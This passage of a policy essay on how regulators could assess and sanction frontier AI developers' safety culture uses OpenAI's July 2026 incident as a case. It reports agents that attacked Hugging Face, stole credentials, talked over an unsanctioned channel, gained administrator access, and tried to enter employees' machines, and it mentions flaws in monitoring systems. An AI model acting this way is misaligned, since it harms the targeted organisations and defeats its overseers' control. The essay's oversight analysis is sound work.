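Both rankings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they order the other three companies differently. xAI's framework scored slightly better than Google DeepMind's and Meta's, but xAI failed the index, whose reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. Meta's whistleblowing policy looks reasonable as written, but the reviewers marked the company down partly because it was enforcing an agreement that bars a person from criticising it. In both cases, a little evidence about conduct led to a lower assessment than the documents alone would have supported.

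The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's models attacked another company. A C for governance gave no particular warning of the attack. The index also recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before giving staff broad access to it. This specific criticism came closer to a warning and was more useful than the overall grade.

### The Hugging Face incident as evidence about OpenAI

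In July 2026 about 700 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, took part in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. They stole internal credentials and copied private code, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The technical side of the incident says little about culture, but the order in which people found out says more. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's reporting supply most of these dates:

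| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI identified its own agents as the source nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. There was evidence on OpenAI's side too, because about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an unsanctioned channel, and some had gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

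The dates alone don't show why the delay happened. Perhaps nobody was watching those systems, in which case OpenAI lacked people or tools. Perhaps someone noticed something odd and assumed it was harmless, or reported it to a manager who was busy with a launch. The last two explanations suggest a problem with culture, and each would need a different remedy. An investigator could find out which explanation is right by finding the first person at OpenAI who saw any sign of the attack and asking what that person did next.

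OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack within about a day of learning of it. This is to its credit, though Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and OpenAI could hardly have expected its own part to stay secret for long. Five weeks later, OpenAI published a detailed report, and outside investigators published theirs the same day.

The July dates also show a weakness in the EU's code. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. Under that rule, the deadline would have been 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. A company that monitors its models badly would almost never miss such a deadline, so a regulator interested in culture should count from the start of the incident instead.

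OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 20 July, the day it identified its agents, it published a post about a model that had repeatedly taken actions it should not have while staff were using it internally. OpenAI had paused access to the model, built a new monitoring system, and then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model found that a resource was gone, began exploring, and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines.

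"Low severity" may be a fair description of the harm done, which was apparently slight, but it understates the case's importance as a warning, because an agent that seeks access nobody asked it to seek could do much more harm elsewhere. OpenAI did respond to these early failures. An assessor would want to know whether the people who supervised internal use passed on the lesson to the people who ran security tests.

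Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with a researcher from another nonprofit. They were first given two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Because they had so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Their published report covers how OpenAI's agents behaved and reasoned. Studying OpenAI's staff would have taken more interviews than six days allow.

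Anthropic's account of its own incidents is more revealing in one respect, because the company admits that reviewers had dismissed warnings, which is some evidence of how its staff treated bad news. But Anthropic chose what to include. For Google, Meta and xAI, outsiders have to rely more on the documents and grades above. A company that has disclosed no comparable incident may be safer than the others, luckier, or less forthcoming.

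### Resignations, letters and dismissals

Employees can describe things that outsiders can't see. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that some researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within one week in February, warning of risks. Their warnings are worth taking seriously because they knew the work and gave up good jobs.

People who resign in public are a highly self-selected group, who tend to hold strong views and be able to afford to leave. Colleagues who think the company is careful have no reason to contact a journalist, and those who are worried but have a mortgage or unsold shares may keep quiet. Open letters have the same problem. If 50 of a company's 5,000 employees sign one, readers can't tell whether only those 50 are worried or whether 1,000 are and only one in 20 was willing to sign.

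A regulator could get better evidence by asking everyone who leaves a safety team the same questions, including those who leave quietly for a better salary. It could also compare the rates at which safety staff and other researchers leave. If safety staff left at twice the rate, the difference would need explaining even if none of them had complained publicly.

A public statement is useful when it makes a claim that someone can check. Mikita Balesni, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. An investigator could check this against records of the talks, which the auditors and OpenAI would both have, but would find much less to check in a statement like "The company has lost its way."

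Balesni is one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He reports that OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Another of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

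OpenAI may have had good grounds, because a company that handles dangerous models has to protect its secrets, even from well-meaning staff. The effect on culture depends on what the three researchers' former colleagues concluded. They will follow the rule if they believe the researchers broke a clear one, but will be less helpful to outsiders if they believe the researchers were too helpful. A regulator could test OpenAI's explanation by checking how it had treated people in sales or product teams who shared similarly sensitive information.

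Whistleblowing channels are supposed to let employees raise concerns without losing their jobs. In the 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the executive responsible for the framework, and a route to the board if the report concerned that executive. It also promised protection from retaliation and no contract terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for this. OpenAI received 25%, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise protection from retaliation. These grades, too, are based on documents. Judging the channels themselves would require records of what employees reported, whether the problems were fixed, and how the employees were treated afterward.

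### The terms for OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor, a new role, is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer for a period with agreed access to models, records and staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's use of third parties mainly to test its models. An embedded assessor can in principle also see how people at the company react to the results.

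In September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord it had signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

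| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment is not yet settled |
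| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of whether models do as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

Assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as unreleased models, source code and training data. For assessing safety culture, the limits on their contact with people matter more. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat.

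Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

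These terms are better in one way than those of a trial that OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices and was accompanied by OpenAI staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

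Critics accept that the new assessments may be useful but deny that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that it would be unusual for an employee not to have access to chat. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Zvi added that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to examine internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as an example.

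OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that a process exists for obtaining statements about what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor.

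The worry about secrets is reasonable and justifies limits on access to source code and model designs, but it is a weaker reason for controlling who talks to whom. An interview about whether managers listen to bad news needs no trade secrets, and assessors already sign agreements on what they may publish. OpenAI's point about standards is partly fair, but the company could have built on a framework that AVERI, an auditing organisation run by a former OpenAI policy leader, had published with 47 co-authors earlier in the year. They defined four levels of assurance and argued that credible audits need deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

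Anthropic made the more ambitious pledge first, but a pledge isn't comparable with a signed agreement. Altman's promise also sounded like employee access until OpenAI wrote down the terms. The two companies should be compared on their terms for who approves the interviewees, whether assessors can read internal messages, and who decides what assessors may publish.

Anthropic's 2025 framework included one check that OpenAI's four assessments lacked. It provided for a third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic was following its own policy. The review covered only procedure, so it could confirm that the responsible executive had received a report before a launch, but not that the decision was sensible. This resembles ticking off the activities in ANZ's repair plan, but it does address the question that Zvi found missing at OpenAI.

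### Which questions could such access answer?

None of OpenAI's assessors is assigned to study its culture, but some will see relevant evidence. Apollo will receive records of behaviour that monitoring systems have flagged and of the changes OpenAI made to training. If both sets of records are dated, Apollo could work out how long OpenAI took to respond to each warning and whether training continued in the meantime, which the Hugging Face dates do not show.

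Transluce's second assessment may be even more informative, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform decisions about releasing models. Safety competes most directly with speed in these decisions. If poor results never changed a release date, better tests would make little difference.

How a company responds to criticism is also evidence of its safety culture. In the summer trial, METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards in live use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. An assessor who returned six months later could check whether the fixes worked and whether OpenAI had looked for similar flaws elsewhere, since a firm that fixes only the flaw it was shown is changing what Schein would call an artifact.

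The access is much less suited to finding out whether employees feel safe to speak. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers would say that managers brush concerns aside. An assessor who interviews 15 of the 100 at random has about a 3% chance of meeting none of the 20. If the company chooses the interviewees, it can leave out all 20. This can happen even in good faith, since a manager asked to name helpful colleagues will probably not think of the ones who complain. The rule about unapproved employees makes the problem worse, because a worried engineer who approaches Apollo has to expect that OpenAI will hear about it.

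The confirmation rule is harder to judge. Publishing every unverified complaint would be unfair to the company, and the NRC also looks for a second method to support what it hears, but it doesn't need the plant to agree. Under OpenAI's rule, the company can be asked to confirm a statement that criticises it. Without internal messages, there is almost no other way to establish an account of an employee's fear. Apollo could partly make up for this by publishing how many confirmations it requested and how many OpenAI refused.

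A regulator could choose one event, such as a delayed launch or an ignored alarm, and ask for every chat message about it sent over two weeks. This is the NRC's event follow-up study, and it would have suited the days between 11 and 20 July. The regulator doesn't need unlimited access to chat, which would intrude on thousands of employees who have done nothing wrong.

### Indicators a regulator could collect

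A regulator can answer most of these questions with figures, largely from the company's own records. Several measures below count time from when the event happened rather than from when the company says it noticed.

The numbers will often be small because a developer may launch only a few major models a year. A careful company whose models happened to pass every test could report no delayed launches for two years. The regulator should therefore read the file behind each case rather than compare totals. It also needs figures from before the repair to tell whether an escalation time of six hours is an improvement.

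No indicator is safe from manipulation, but it is difficult to manipulate several at once. A company that classifies anomalies as trivial to improve its escalation time will find that more of its serious incidents have precursors nobody followed up, and these will show up as repeat failures. The indicators proposed here are therefore meant to be read together:

| Indicator | Data source | Easiest way to game it |
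|---|---|---|
| Time from an anomaly to its escalation to someone who can stop the work | Automatic monitoring logs, matched with internal messages | Classify most anomalies as too minor to count |
| Share of serious incidents that the company found before outsiders did | Incident files, checked against reports from victims and researchers | Add many trivial incidents that the company found itself |
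| Launches or training runs delayed on safety grounds, and for how long | Launch plans as first approved, and minutes of the decision | Announce an unrealistic date internally, then call the delay a safety decision |
| Share of safety staff's recommendations that leaders rejected | Written advice and decision records, including drafts | Talk advisers out of an objection before they write it down |
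| Incidents with the same cause as an earlier one | Root-cause analyses, which an outsider classifies | Describe each cause so narrowly that no two match |
| Share of each team who expect support if they hold up a launch | Monthly random survey, with answers sent straight to the regulator | Coach staff, or merge a worried team with a contented one |
| Pay, promotion and dismissal of people who raised concerns, compared with similar colleagues | Personnel records, with names held by a third party | Give another reason for the dismissal, such as a breach of confidentiality |
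| Share of internal safety reports that led to a change, and how long it took | Reporting-channel log, checked against changes to code and procedures | Make small changes quickly and leave expensive ones "under review" |
| Computing power that safety teams received, compared with what leaders had promised | Logs of the company's computing clusters | Relabel product work as safety research |
| Assessors' requests for records or interviews that the company refused or delayed | The assessors' own log | Agree a narrow scope beforehand, so that awkward requests fall outside it |

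## Which laws could carry such a sanction against an AI developer

A regulator needs a legal right to a developer's records to collect indicators like these, and the power to impose and maintain a restriction to act on them. Neither Europe nor the United States has a law written to sanction an AI developer's culture, but several existing powers could partly serve that purpose. For each power, a regulator would want to know whether it allows a continuing restriction, whether it can be applied to safety culture, who verifies that the developer has fixed the problems, and what ends the restriction.

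### Europe: promises the Commission can make binding

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, mostly through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how these powers escalate. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and request measures under Article 93. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum fine could exceed €9 billion.

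A fine of any size is still paid once, so Article 93 matters most here. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to do three things:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain general duties such as documentation
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU
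- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request. The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. A company's risk culture is relevant mainly to those duties, so the Commission would probably have to evaluate a model before requesting changes to that culture.

Article 93 also contains the nearest European equivalent of an Australian enforceable undertaking. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a provider whose model poses systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

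The article doesn't mention an independent reviewer, a target state or a condition for ending the commitments. The provider and the Commission could add these, since the provider offers the commitments and the Commission can reject a weak offer. Christoph compares the mechanism to commitments in EU competition law, where companies often accept an outside trustee who reports to the Commission. Amazon accepted one in 2022, but its commitments run for a fixed five or seven years. The Commission could therefore easily borrow the outside check, but would have to add a rule that the commitments last until the provider passes it.

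Whether a company's commitments can cover safety culture depends on what counts as reducing a systemic risk. A rule that lets safety staff stop a dangerous test clearly counts, but it is less clear that a promise that employees will feel able to report bad news does. Probably nobody would object if the company offered that promise. If it refused, the Commission would have to argue that its evaluation of a model had revealed a fault in the organisation that built it.

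### What the Commission can see, and when it can act

The Commission has strong powers of technical access, and OpenAI's embedded assessors have nothing comparable. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, it can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This can include everything the provider's own employees have access to, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

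But all of that access is to the model. The Commission could use Article 91 to request incident files and records of decisions that bear on compliance, which would supply several of the indicators above. Articles 91 to 93 don't provide for interviewing employees or inspecting offices, though the Commission can do both under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It could learn from records that nobody delayed a launch, but it would need the company's cooperation to ask the engineers why.

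The regulation is stricter about outside experts than the Australian arrangements that let a bank choose and pay its reviewer. The Commission appoints the expert and must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research would have to explain their agreements with OpenAI. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so a strict reading could exclude many of the people who understand them best. Under the regulation, these ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, which seems sensible while the pool is so small.

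A provider can contest preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine. It has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file but may not show it to the provider. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever supplied it. These rules would help the Commission protect employees who had criticised their managers.

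The Commission can also order interim measures before it finishes an investigation, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if a first look suggests a breach of the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. This is the closest any of these authorities comes to the NRC's hold on Davis-Besse. But keeping a model off the market doesn't stop a company from training it or using it internally. A company might also argue in court that procedural rules can't give the Commission a power like this if the Act itself doesn't.

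Even after the Commission has made a company's commitments binding and declared that there are no further grounds for action, it can reopen the case if the company breaks those commitments, if the Commission relied on misleading information, or if the risks change significantly.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations.

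Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies but could delay them until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the information requests. None of these reports describes a binding commitment or a restriction under Article 93.

The AI Act may not apply, because it has exemptions for research and the models were being tested when they escaped. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could also show a failure to assess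 risks during internal research.

The two theories differ on whether a regulator can act on a poor safety culture before a model escapes. On the official's reading, the Commission can act after an escape but can't sanction the careless testing that made it likely. On the second theory, poor risk assessment is itself the breach, so a regulator could look for it at a company whose models have not yet escaped. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, so a court may have to decide.

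Staffing is also a limit. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In May, before the powers applied, he wrote that the unit responsible for the riskiest models was small. A culture assessment in the NRC's style, with paired interviewers and observed meetings, would take up much of such a unit's time.

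### What California alleges against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone furthest in blaming culture. On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but has not yet had to prove them.

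California relies on two legal theories against OpenAI. The first is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which under California law means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

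Neither theory makes a bad culture illegal. California uses culture to explain the violations. To support this, it alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped, and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If the state can prove these allegations, they will be better evidence of culture than any published framework, because they concern what people did after a warning.

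The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number means little unless we know how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each case was. A developer that looked harder for such cases would also find more of them.

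The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas during the investigation with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, it suggests that OpenAI was reluctant to share bad news with a regulator, but OpenAI might also have been following cautious legal advice because a lawsuit was obviously coming.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state was targeting one company for a problem that all the major labs have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the company's technical reports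 and stronger safeguards.

The reply about other labs is partly persuasive. If careful and careless developers lose control of their agents equally often, the cause is probably technical. But it could also be a shared culture, since the labs compete with one another and hire from the same small group of people. Comparing what each lab did after its first warning would help distinguish these explanations. The case is still at the allegation stage, and no court has ruled that OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

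### What a California court could order

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents against each of two defendants, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers instead.

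An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, would be more useful for changing the company. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that this could mean required monitoring systems and secure test environments. An injunction continues to restrict the company because breaking it can lead to further penalties. The judge could appoint an outside monitor, and the order could last until the monitor confirms that the new safeguards work.

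A judge would more readily order a locked test environment than a change in how managers respond to an engineer's doubts, because the remedy has to fit the violation. A settlement could go further, since the parties can agree to terms a judge might hesitate to impose. For example, OpenAI could promise to meet targets for how staff escalate concerns and let a reviewer approved by the state check whether it has met them. It would have more reason to agree to this if it expected to lose in court.

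A lawsuit would also normally let each side demand the other's relevant documents and question witnesses under oath before trial. The state could ask for the internal messages of July 2026 and find out who first noticed the attack, which OpenAI's embedded assessors can't do by reading chat. But a case like this can easily take years, and by the end the culture it describes may have been replaced by a better or worse one.

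### The 2025 memorandum and the safety committee

California already had an agreement with OpenAI. In October 2025 the company finished reorganising its for-profit business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had to decide whether to object. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) claims that California secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose, that "safety will be prioritized" and that OpenAI stays in the state.

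Those concessions are in a memorandum between OpenAI and Bonta's office, and Delaware published parallel terms. The most relevant ones concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

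On paper this is a strong structure of the kind Hopkins recommends. It gives people outside the profit-making company the power to say no, and it directly addresses the conflict between safety and other goals. But it doesn't require anyone to check whether the committee uses that power. A committee that has never halted anything may have had no cause to, or may learn about each launch too late to stop it. Its minutes and the dates on which members received test results would help show which. The committee's clearest power is also over releases, but the July attack came from models being tested.

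Enforcement is indirect. Both attorneys general supervise charities, so they could go to court if the nonprofit neglected its mission or OpenAI broke its commitments. They would have to persuade a judge that "prioritising" safety required a particular decision. Neither of the two claims Bonta brought in November was for breach of the memorandum, though he named the nonprofit as a defendant. Consumer law violations and nuisance may have been easier to prove than a breach.

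Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes an earlier letter, sent in May, in which a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked the attorney general to revisit the deal because of new evidence from the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The coalition thought the deal didn't adequately protect the nonprofit's mission. Without regular outside reports on an agreement, the attorney general depends on other people's lawsuits to learn how it is working.

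### State laws that enforce a company's own plan

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This turns a company's own promises into legal duties, so their wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI denied this and argued that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk was combined with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

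A dispute like this is about what a document means, so resolving it won't reveal whether anyone at OpenAI asked for the safeguards and was overruled. The law also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises, since a framework that commits them to little is hard to violate.

The whistleblower rules are the part of SB 53 most relevant to safety culture. They protect certain employees who report serious dangers, and they require large developers to offer those employees an anonymous internal channel. The developer must update the person who made the report every month and inform its officers and directors of reports and responses every quarter. A supervisor could learn a lot from these records, but the law doesn't assign anyone to inspect them routinely.

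Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act places a new AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which investigated Promontory in 2015. The department is a promising place for the office because its staff know from experience how a paid reviewer can soften a report. But the office will mainly collect and publish information, and it can't limit a developer's growth while a repair is unfinished.

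Outside audits may also help. California passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. How much audits reveal will depend on what auditors are asked to check. An auditor asked only whether a company followed its framework can pass a company whose staff are afraid to speak, as long as the forms are complete. An auditor could learn about culture by choosing five launches and finding out what happened to each objection. A yearly audit restricts a company only if the law makes some permission depend on the result.

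### The Federal Trade Commission and the White House accord

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The inquiry may end without any accusation.

If the FTC brought a case, it could settle by consent order, which a company can accept without admitting that it broke the law. Such an order can require a new programme, changes to the board and regular outside assessments, with penalties if the company later breaks the order. Facebook's privacy orders worked this way. The second also required an independent privacy committee on the board, so the FTC can use these orders to change how a company is run.

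An FTC order normally lasts 20 years and then ends, even if the company has fixed nothing. A company that fixes its problems in three years is still bound for the remaining 17 unless it persuades the agency to change the order. The FTC could address this by agreeing with the company on a heavy restriction that ends once the repairs are verified, inside a longer order that keeps the assessments going. The Federal Reserve did something similar when it lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap while leaving the rest of its order in place.

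The White House accord, signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. But if a company publicly claims to follow the accord and doesn't, a state or the FTC might call the claim deceptive, much as California argues about OpenAI's statements on testing. The penalty would be for the false statement, so the company could avoid another one by making fewer public claims.

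### What a bank supervisor has that these authorities lack

Banks and nuclear reactor operators need licences, and their supervisors can attach conditions to those licences. This is why APRA could sanction Commonwealth Bank without first proving in court that it had broken a law, and why the NRC got FENOC to agree not to restart its reactor. A frontier developer needs no comparable licence to train a model in the United States. New York requires developers to register, but registration only identifies them to the state. An American authority therefore usually has to prove a violation, or threaten to, before it can impose anything.

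Bank and nuclear supervisors also inspect firms when nothing has gone wrong, so they know what a firm was like before an incident and can compare it with others. Investigators of AI developers arrive after an incident and have to reconstruct the earlier culture from messages and memories. The EU's information requests could provide part of this baseline if they became routine, but they would not let supervisors observe launch decisions as they are made.

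The third difference is the power to act before harm. The Commission has some of this power through its interim measures. A California court could in theory order precautions against a future nuisance, but the state sued only after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models. Such audits would come earlier, but they would examine models, so they would have the same limitation as Article 92.

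For now a regulator would have to assemble the sanction from parts, and the missing parts would have to come from a negotiated text:

| Power | Continuing restriction? | Can it reach culture? | Who verifies? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, on the EU market or through binding commitments | Only through commitments or measures linked to systemic risk | The Commission, with experts it appoints | Not stated; commitments could say |
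| California suit | Yes, if the state wins an injunction or OpenAI settles | As evidence; as a remedy mainly by settlement | The court, or a monitor if one is appointed | The court's order or the settlement |
| 2025 memorandum | The safety committee can halt a release | Through board structure and directors' duties | The committee and the attorneys general; no routine outside review | No repair to complete, so no exit test |
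| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No, mainly penalties | Slightly, through SB 53's whistleblower rules | State officials, largely from company reports | Reporting duties continue |
| State audit laws | Not through an audit alone | Depends on the auditor's question | Outside auditors | Illinois audits recur yearly |
| FTC consent order | Yes | Yes, if the order covers governance and incentives | Outside assessors and the FTC | Usually a date, 20 years on |
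| White House accord | No enforceable one | Through promised controls and a board committee | An outside auditor | Nothing binding to end |

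## Drafting a sanction for an AI developer, and the objections to it

Whichever legal power a regulator uses, it must first decide what the company will lose until it repairs its culture. Requiring extra capital suits a bank, whose failures mostly cost money, better than a frontier developer, which can do other kinds of harm and earns money much faster.

### Choosing the burden

Four burdens are plausible: a cash deposit, a cap on the computing power used for training, a hold on new releases, and limits on how the developer uses its own models internally. They differ in how much they would hurt the developer, how easily a regulator could check compliance, and how much safety work they would block.

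A deposit is the closest equivalent to a bank's capital add-on, but it would cost a leading developer very little. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. A $1 billion deposit is less than six days of that revenue, and the company would get it back, so the cost is the return it could have earned in the meantime. At the six-point gap used for the Australian banks, that cost is $60 million a year, or about eight hours of revenue. The deposit would have to be about $54 billion to cost the company 5% of its revenue each year.

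Developers spend so much on chips and staff that they may have less cash than their revenue suggests, but investors can supply more. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A deposit works better as a bond that the company forfeits if it knowingly claims a repair it hasn't made. Losing $1 billion costs almost 17 times as much as having it locked up for a year, and the penalty makes sham repairs less attractive.

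A cap on training compute, the computing power used to make a model, would hurt a developer much more, and data-centre logs would help a regulator check it. The difficulty is deciding what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include computing power spent on failed runs or on generating artificial training data. A cap on everything the company computes would avoid most of these arguments, but it would also count safety work. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run them. At that rate, a company that uses 50 units to run its agents would need another 10 to monitor them, and under a total cap it could free some of those 10 by monitoring less.

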